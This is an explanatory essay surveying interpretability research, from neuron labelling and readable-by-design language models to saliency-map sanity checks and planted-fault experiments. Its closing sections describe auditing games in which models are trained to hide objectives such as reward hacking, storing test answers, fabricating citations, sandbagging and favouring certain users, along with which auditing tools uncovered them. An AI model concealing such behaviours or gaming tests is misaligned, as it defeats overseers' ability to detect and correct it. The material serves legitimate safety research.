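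For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. He acknowledges that these numbers depend on how strongly a neuron must respond to a text for that text to count, and on what qualifies as one job.

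In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. The 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, as the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. It reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. The sample is large enough to estimate that share to within about four percentage points, but there is more uncertainty about what counts as one meaning.

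The dispute centres on that definition. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition is too loose and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization, and it explains how the meanings came to share a neuron. But someone who knew only the label "iy" would not have predicted that the neuron would detect "do it yourself". Diagnosis depends on such predictions, so a neuron that makes sense after the fact may still be of limited use.

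Other cases are more favourable to him. He found a neuron that responded to "pr", to scrambled-looking web addresses and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both. A labelling tool without those steps would have recorded three unrelated meanings, so earlier projects may well have underestimated how many neurons are readable.

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition could persist elsewhere in the network. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, but the list of numbers that carries each token's information from layer to layer has only 1,600 entries, so the neurons can't all write to it in directions at right angles to one another. Most users of probes and sparse autoencoders study these lists, and they would still have to separate overlapping signals.

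### Whether a short explanation exists

Naming the neurons would also leave their combinations unexplained. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a behaviour may depend on hundreds of neurons at once. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to an MIT Technology Review article cited in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This need not contradict the figure of 90%, since labelling each neuron is a small part of understanding how they work together. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Cammarata agrees that the importance of combinations is an open question.

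He expects the task to get easier as it proceeds, though, because each neuron's explanation has to fit those of the neurons it connects to, like the words in a crossword. He even suggests that mapping a whole network may be simpler than picking out one vague concept such as deception. He calls his larger hope, that interpretability could soon become tractable, highly speculative.

Others doubt that large networks have any explanation short enough for people to use. In 2024 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that, for fundamental reasons, he did not expect anyone ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, although researchers might find interesting clues (quoted in Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender*). *The Beauty of Something Grown* reports that Chris Olah of Anthropic, a founder of the field, has said that much of what networks contain may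 be unobservable "dark matter".

A ten-word label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would fill about three million words without describing any connections, and current models are far larger. A summary helps only if a few components produce most of the output. If 1,000 components contribute equally, a graph of any ten accounts for only 1% of the output. How many components matter probably varies by behaviour. Recalling a capital city may use a compact circuit, while the tone of a long answer may depend on small contributions from across the model.

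An incomplete explanation can be enough to repair a model. The doctor who corrected the asthma graph needed only one of the model's 56 terms. An engineer can stop searching once a change to a few features removes a fault on new prompts without causing others. Ruling out faults that nobody has noticed is much harder, because any unexamined combination of features might contain one.

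## Training experiments with models built to be readable

Researchers can give a model a readable structure before training it, instead of searching for its features afterward. The pneumonia model had such a structure. More recently, researchers have trained language models that contain named concepts or have few enough connections for a person to trace.

### The case against explaining black boxes

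Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment should use models that people can read directly. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the original, unreadable one. If the imitation matched the original on every case, nobody would need the original. An imperfect imitation gives a wrong account of some cases, and one that agrees with the original 90% of the time does so for one case in ten.

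Even a second model that closely matches the first model's predictions can give the wrong reason for them. Suppose a model uses age and criminal record, which both correlate with race, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A second model based on race could reproduce most of the predictions, although the first never receives race as an input. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American bail and parole decisions.

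COMPAS also illustrates her claim that many black boxes are unnecessary. It requires more than 130 pieces of information about a person. A learning algorithm called CORELS found three rules that were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. They are also less prone to typing errors because they need fewer entries. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one.

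Rudin's argument is strongest for structured data with meaningful inputs, where she finds that simple and complicated models usually perform about equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions considerably.

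The argument is weaker against explanations that don't try to imitate the whole model. A claim such as "deleting this sentence changes the answer" can be true without predicting anything else the model does, and anyone who can run the model can check it. Rudin herself accepts that a post hoc explanation would have exposed a medical network's reliance on the word "portable" in X-ray images, a word that described the equipment rather than the patient.

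Her examples also depend on inputs like age, which means much the same thing in every record. Raw text lacks such inputs, because the meaning of a word like "bank" depends on the words around it. A model with one curve per token could not represent "not bad" correctly. Adding a term for every pair of tokens would make the model unreadable, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion pairs. Something has to combine the tokens into meaningful units first, and in a language model those units are the learned features.

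### One curve for each input

The pneumonia model belongs to a family now usually called explainable boosting machines. Training starts with a flat curve for each input. The program fits a very small decision tree to the current errors using only the first input, then adds a fraction of the tree's prediction to that input's curve. It does the same for each of the other inputs in turn and repeats the cycle many times. At the end, it can discard the trees and keep only the heights of the curves.

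This design did not reduce accuracy on the pneumonia data, but a readable curve can still mislead someone about what to repair. Suppose an asthma diagnosis and an inhaler prescription always appear together in the records. To fit the data, their curves must lower the risk score by a total of 1, and training updates them in turn, with each step correcting a tenth of the remaining error. The asthma curve first lowers the score by 0.1, then the inhaler curve by 0.09, then the asthma curve by another 0.081, and so on until their totals reach about 0.53 and 0.47. If a doctor deleted only the asthma curve, the inhaler curve would still lower the score by 0.47, so nearly half the fault would remain.

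### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck gives a neural network named quantities that raw data doesn't provide. The first part of the network turns an image or text into scores for concepts that people chose. The second part predicts the answer from those scores alone, often with a weighted sum. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the answers, and penalises errors in predicting either.

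A concept's score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem called leakage. Suppose a model with a "sport" concept in its bottleneck has to predict whether the next pronoun is "she" or "he". Training might push the sport score to 0.9 in reports of women's matches and 0.6 in reports of men's. Someone who counts any score above 0.5 as "present" would miss this difference. But if the weight from "sport" to "she" is 10, the 0.3 difference adds 3 to the logit for "she" and multiplies the odds of "she" over "he" by about 20.

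Changing the sport score would have exactly the effect the weight predicts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attribution can be right about what a score does to the output even when the score's name is incomplete. An investigator would have to keep the sport the same and vary the players' gender to expose the leak.

One remedy is to train the second part on the true concept labels instead of the predicted scores, so that it never learns to use the extra information, but the labels must then contain everything the task needs. No list of concepts covers everything in ordinary text, so designers of language models usually add a channel for what the list leaves out.

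### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs built a concept layer into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. To get the concepts, they had another language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouped the 14 million different tags into just over 33,000 concepts. They trained a classifier to find these concepts in the full training data, about 11 billion passages. Steerling learned from 1.2 trillion tokens in its main training run and another 150 billion afterwards.

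Steerling fills in hidden tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always predicting the next one. Before it calculates the logits, the concept layer divides the final activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of the directions for named concepts, u is a similar sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it divides into the same three parts. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token.

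The division is exact, but that is weak evidence that the concepts matter. The remainder, ε, is whatever the other two parts miss, so random directions would also give an exact division. Madsen and colleagues tried a strict bottleneck, which has no remainder, in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters and found that it did noticeably worse. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four continuations, it levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a remainder. Guessing gives 25%, so the strict version lost nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. The team kept the remainder and randomly dropped parts of it during training to discourage the model from relying on it.

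The final instruction-tuned version has a reported "concept contribution" of 89%. This measure adds the absolute sizes of the contributions from k and u, then divides by the total for all three contributions. The same figure can describe very different situations, as these invented examples show.

| Named concepts | Unnamed concepts | Remainder | Logit | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
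| 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 89% |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 89% |
| 4 | −4 | 1 | 1 | 89% |

The named concepts explain most of the logit only in the first case. In the last, the two kinds of concept cancel each other out, so the whole logit comes from the remainder.

People who saw lists of words characteristic of a concept rated the fit of the automatic names at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. This gives the names some support, but it doesn't test how the trained model uses them. To test that, a language model judged whether the tokens that each concept promotes in the trained model matched its name, and the average score was 3.8 out of 5. A "sport" concept that promotes "match" and "goal" could score well on this test even if it also carried information about gender.

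A more direct test is to strengthen a concept and read what the model then writes. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts that Madsen and colleagues tested never became active, however strongly they pushed the model towards them. So a concept with a name and a direction didn't always work as a control. They then added training that rewarded the model for responding, and the average strength of the requested concept in its text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2 by the end of the second run. The added training makes the concepts more useful for changing behaviour, but a response learned this way doesn't show that the same concept caused an earlier failure.

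The design also helps with input attribution. Steerling's training inputs regularly include hidden tokens, so an analyst can hide a word without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. Madsen and colleagues also use the hidden token as the baseline for integrated gradients, though the points between it and a real word still don't correspond to any token.

The comparison models had different training data and used 2 to 16 times as much compute, so it is hard to say how much the readable design lowers performance at this size. The averages below cover seven tests before instruction tuning and six partly different tests afterwards.

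| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling as within about 10% of comparable models on average, but that figure is from before instruction tuning. After tuning, it trails the three strongest models in the table by 18 to 22 points. The concept layer may not be the cause of this gap, since the instruction tuning also differed.

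For a cleaner comparison, they trained smaller models with and without the concept layer across a roughly thousandfold range of compute. They conclude that the layer does not reduce performance more at larger scales, and all four of their readability measures improved with compute. However, their fitted curves imply that next-token models with the layer would eventually reach a lower loss than models without it, 1.19 compared with 1.86. The layer probably handicaps the smallest models, where it makes up about 89% of the parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling, so extending the curves to much larger models is risky.

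### Models with very few connections

Researchers can also make a network easier to read by limiting its connections, without choosing any concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few of the model's internal channels, which made the model less likely to spread a concept across many channels.

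To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could perform the task with every other component fixed at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct token. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted Python code equally well.

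One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The full circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. Gao and colleagues also found that removing the circuits badly damaged performance, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

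Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and checks whether the average passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In a text of ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the threshold separates the two cases. In a text of 20 tokens, two opening brackets also give 0.1, and the model will close only one of them.

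Those numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict this kind of failure, and the complete model did make the mistake on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could also fool the sparse model by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment. These results are better evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuit, because they show that the explanation predicts errors on new inputs.

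Even in a circuit as small as the quotation circuit, a name like "quote detector" may describe only what a component does in these prompts. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but this task uses only nine of them, and some components have other roles elsewhere in Python code. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing everything outside the circuit at its average is an imperfect test of faithfulness. They studied only three circuits closely, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

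*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. That would make circuits easier to check, but one weight can contribute differently to several circuits, so an explanation from one task may not apply to another.

### The distance to frontier models

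Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues have not scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable. They think this kind of model is unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities, and hope instead to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

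Steerling is much larger, but the biggest open model in Young's tests has about 86 times as many parameters. Steerling's training also stopped at instruction tuning, so it provides no evidence about whether named concepts would stay accurate through reinforcement learning, which developers of frontier models use heavily.

A readable model might still help explain a larger one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed a feature for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and used a bridge to transfer the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change to a feature for lines ending in a colon had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers. For a frontier model, they suggest limiting the method to a narrow set of important behaviours,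 such as deception or refusals, because covering everything the model does would take too much compute.

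## Controlled experiments with faults planted in advance

Frontier models are unlikely to be interpretable by design, so engineers have to explain them with post hoc methods and need to know which of these methods can find a fault. The most direct way to test a method is to plant a fault for it to find. Researchers train a model to have a particular defect, confirm that the defect is present, and give the model to an investigator who doesn't know what the defect is. They then score the investigator's diagnosis against the defect they planted.

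A method that correctly diagnoses most faulty models could still report the same fault in models that don't have it. Suppose a method flags nine out of ten faulty models and eight out of ten sound ones. If half of all models are faulty, a flagged model has a 53% chance of being faulty, barely more than the 50% chance before the test. Careful experimenters therefore also test the method on sound models or on networks that have learned nothing.

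### Explanations of untrained networks

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by its importance to a network's prediction. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recalculated the map at each step. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

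Maps of plain gradients changed when layers were random, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any trained model. People can easily mistake the outline of a bird for an explanation of the answer "bird", because they expect the network to use the part of the image that shows the bird.

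Randomizing the network's top layers hardly changed how the integrated gradients map looked, and the bird was still visible. But ranking pixels by their signed values gave an order that had no correlation with the original one. With the usual black baseline, integrated gradients always gives a black pixel zero and can give a bright pixel a large value, so a white digit on a black background stands out whatever the network has learned.

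*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of these tests depends on the images. If a picture shows only a bird, a correct map and an edge detector highlight the same pixels. The paper instead uses images with two objects and trains networks to classify one of them, so a correct map has to highlight that object. Guided backpropagation passed this test, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The 2018 failure therefore shows that a plausible map is weak evidence about a network, but it doesn't show that guided backpropagation ignores the network on every task.

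Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They also included a control in which a token received new random numbers each time it appeared, so it had no consistent representation. A language model labelled 100 features per autoencoder and then judged from each label whether marked tokens really activated the feature.

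In the largest model, the label scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained network, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained network scored higher than the random ones. Earlier work on one-layer models had also found a clear gap between trained and random networks. The test can therefore be useful on some models, but it worked worst on the models most like those people want to explain.

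A random network can score well because it still responds to the same token in a similar way each time. A feature that responds only to the word "serendipitous" is easy to label, and the label predicts its activity perfectly, even if the network has learned nothing about the word. Heap and colleagues looked for such features by using entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of two bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained network, as expected if features there were more abstract, but stayed low in the random networks. The autoencoders had found different kinds of features in the trained and random networks, but the usual score did not reflect the difference.

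*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this kind of control to interpretability in general. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it ran many tests without correcting for chance results. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

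Its proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on B random networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

In one experiment, probes read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 random versions on any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did better on the trained model than on the random versions only in the middle layers.

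The sentiment result shows that a probe can read sentiment from a network that hasn't worked it out, because words such as "awful" are already in the input and random layers preserve enough of them for the probe to use. BERT may still represent sentiment. The paper makes the same point about parts of speech, and suggests measuring how much the trained network adds to what a random one provides. For the latitude and longitude of places, probes on the token embeddings of a small Pythia model explained about 45% of the variation before any layer had run. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the network had learned something about geography beyond what its embeddings contained.

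Beating random networks can show that an explanation depends on training, but not whether it leaves out a second route, as in the earlier case where each of two complete routes looks like the whole explanation when the other is disabled. Forcing a component on can reveal the missing route. Suppose two components, A and B, each copy an on/off input, and the output is on if either component is on. If a researcher forces A on while the input is off, the output comes on, but an explanation that mentions only B predicts that it stays off. Only an explanation that includes both components predicts the output correctly in every case. This test is harder to run in a large network, where nobody knows in advance which components to force.

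### Shortcuts planted in image classifiers

Tests on random networks show when a method would produce an explanation of anything. To find out whether a method can identify a particular fault, researchers need networks that have learned that fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on pictures of birds and dogs, with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to rely on them.

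They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that puts all the importance on the background. On their similarity scale, identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while two variants of gradient smoothing scored under 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 on a more lenient comparison, but its target was each method's own map of the empty background, so it partly measured how consistent each method was with itself. Most of the methods did highlight the planted background, at least for someone who already knew to check it.

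The maps were much less useful for mislabelled data. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared each mislabelled image's map with the one from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the method. This makes sense, because a network that has learned to call a certain dog a bird may still base its answer on the dog's pixels. The fault is in the label, which the map doesn't show. Influence functions seem better suited to this fault.

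In the same experiment, 54 people played quality testers at a company selling software that recognises dog breeds. They saw pictures, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the software for sale. For a sound model, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 with three different kinds of map. For a model trained on mislabelled images, they were 1, 2 and 1, but most people said their reason was the model's wrong predictions, not the maps. The model that relied on backgrounds got 2, 2 and 3. A majority noticed that its maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. This case is more worrying for diagnosis because a shortcut can give correct predictions on the available test data, as the asthma rule did, and then only the explanation can reveal it.

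In a follow-up experiment, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) separated faults that the investigator already suspects from faults that nobody has thought of. Their motivating example, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, is an engineer who receives a medical model without knowing that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-rays. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dogs, adding a tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class, such as children before puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the artefact to a clean image switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

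Both kinds of network then received images with the tag, and the maps should have highlighted the tag only for the faulty networks. The table shows how closely the maps matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Network | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| | Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | Relies on the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
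| | Ignores the tag | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | Relies on the tag | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| | Ignores the tag | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

With the dog pictures, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more when the network ignored it. Guided backpropagation scored highest on faulty networks but often scored high on sound ones too. The clearest difference was for integrated gradients on the hand X-rays, at 0.67 against 0.46. An engineer with only one network would still have trouble using that difference, because a single map doesn't show what score to expect from a sound network.

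If the engineer doesn't know about the tag, the available images may not include it. On images without the tag, the maps of faulty and sound networks had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 under three of the four methods. This is weak similarity by Adebayo and colleagues' rule of thumb, so the shortcut had changed something in the maps. But a map can't highlight a tag that is not in the picture, and the engineer has no sound version of the network for comparison. The conclusion that such maps would not alert the engineer therefore holds, even though the maps differed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some types of explanation may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a common scale for comparing all types on this task.

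The experiment also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept, such as stripes, using example images that the user collects. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when users tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms than the maps. When users tested only ordinary medical concepts, the faulty and sound networks looked alike. A concept method can thus confirm a fault only if someone already suspects it. Neither TCAV nor the maps reliably detected the blurred background, even when the experimenters knew about it.

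Influence functions did respond to all three artefacts. When the test image contained the artefact, more of the training images ranked most influential contained it too. An engineer looking through those images might have noticed the artefact, but this again required choosing a test image that contained it. Adebayo and colleagues also warn about a common quality measure for this method, the share of top-ranked images in the same class as the test image. A shortcut can raise that share, which would increase confidence in the faulty network.

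In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, only one of two groups received a warning about possible artefacts. The table gives the median rating for recommending the model, where 5 means "definitely".

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
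| Smoothed gradient map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without an explanation, people tended to recommend the faulty model. Every kind of explanation lowered their rating of it to the middle of the scale, but influential images also lowered their rating of the sound model to the middle, so people may have just become less certain. Only people who had both TCAV and the warning, which they would not get outside an experiment, rejected the faulty model.

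### Auditing games with language models

Developers of language models usually worry about habits, such as flattering users or faking success, rather than reliance on a mark in the input. In an auditing game, researchers train such a habit into a model and challenge others to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and trained the model to conceal it. The objective was related to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to earn high ratings in training. Three of four teams found the objective.

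The game also produced two techniques that need no access to the model's internals. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The other removes the chat format and lets the model continue plain text. Both rely on the chance that a model has learned to keep a secret only when it speaks as the assistant. But in another game, by Taylor and colleagues, investigators with access only to the models' inputs and outputs could not identify models that deliberately performed badly on tests.

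Four teams and one model provide limited evidence. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 20% and 99%. Once the teams know the answer, they also can't repeat the exercise to compare tools. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and used a language model as the investigator.

Their models have 14 hidden behaviours. These include inventing citations when users ask for sources on AI safety, passing the tests for an impossible coding problem by storing the expected answers, giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. All the models in the main experiment started from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model.

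Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one version on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the other on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had shown it. Many of the resulting models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers added one of two kinds of training against confession. The milder kind trained the model to imitate evasive answers, and the stricter kind also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two kinds of training against confession gave 56 models.

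The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model and write its system prompt, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. With 16 attempts per model, each tool's score is based on 896 investigations.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
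|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the target's answer, which the target then has to continue. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them and returns the results. The three techniques were of no use without the helper, largely because the investigator rarely used them well. The investigator never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could use prefilling, it often wrote openings that the target would probably have produced anyway.

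Tools that use the target's activations helped only with the easiest group, the models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training. Five such tools raised the average success rate for this group from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the conversation-trained models with the same secrecy training, success stayed at about 34%. On the models with stricter secrecy training, these tools lowered success by three to four percentage points. Activation oracles were among the better tools and beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any of the four groups.

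Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. A document-trained model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. But Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model while tuning their tools, so the case is not a fully independent test. Even here, the autoencoder did worse than activation oracles, which found the behaviour in 14 of 16 attempts, and two of the helper techniques, which found it in 15.

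Making a model write the user's messages worked especially well on the one that favoured Anthropic's staff. It invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with milder secrecy training. None of the tools that read activations helped detect this behaviour.

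### Why useful evidence often didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues chose their tool designs partly by checking whether the output contained clues to the hidden behaviour. Some tools passed this check but still failed to improve the investigations. In the model that stored test answers, a sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems. This was a relevant clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for stored answers. Another model became more cheerful as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the investigator misread it as flattery.

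Tools could also distract the investigator from faults it would otherwise have found. With chat alone, it identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but with Petri's transcripts it did so in only 37. With the transcripts, it questioned the target about a third as often, and many of its questions followed up suspicions they had raised, such as self-preservation. But Petri's transcripts also raised detection of a model that deferred to users from 17 attempts to 41. An investigator would do best to use both approaches, but the benchmark tests tools only one at a time.

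Steering towards honesty did the most harm. Researchers derived a direction by comparing honest and dishonest answers, then added it to the target's activations. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its effort on these false leads.

The results reflect the skill of one fairly small investigator model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same information. They also measure detection more than diagnosis. An investigator can report that a model invents citations without being able to identify which conversations taught it to do so or which internal features produce the behavior. None of the tools searched the training data, so the benchmark provides no evidence about training-data attribution. The scoring is also lenient, because nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right, even though a developer would have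 to test all ten.

### Hints planted in a prompt

Hint tests of chain of thought, which plant the cause of a single answer, also need a control, because a model sometimes changes its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. When it answers them again with a hint, it switches to the suggested answer 200 times, and when it answers them again without one, it switches to the suggested answer 50 times. About 50 of the 200 switches would then probably have happened anyway, and a chain of thought that omits the hint may be accurate for those. If the model mentions the hint in 60 of the 200 cases, the apparent rate is 30%, but the rate among switches caused by the hint is closer to 40%.

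A hint is also an unusually easy cause for a model to report, because it is a sentence in the prompt that the model could quote. A habit from training doesn't appear in the prompt, so a model that always mentions hints might still be unable to report that it flatters users because training rewarded flattery.

### How planted faults differ from natural ones

All these experiments require the experimenters to know the fault, which limits the kinds of fault they can study. A tag in the corner of an X-ray has a definite location, so the correct map is easy to draw. The asthma fault came from how hospitals treated their patients, which no pixel or word in the record would have shown. The poor results for the blurred background suggest that methods that find tags may do worse on causes that are spread out or hard to see.

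Fine-tuning may also leave clearer traces than pretraining. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A language-model investigator could infer the subject of the training data much better by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning than by prompting. When a fault develops gradually over pretraining, there is no clean earlier version of the model to use for this comparison.

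The way researchers plant a fault can matter as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, but only 22.2% of the time on conversation-trained models with the stricter kind. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. On the harder group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat alone. Plain-text continuation with a helper reached 86.6% on the easier group, probably in part because it prompts a model trained on documents to write more of them. It could score this well and still be poor at finding a fault that no document describes.

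In some respects, though, planted faults are harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questioning, whereas the model that got its indentation wrong did not hide the error. Their scoring can also undercount successes, because an investigator who correctly reported one of the quirks Llama had before the experiment would have received no credit.

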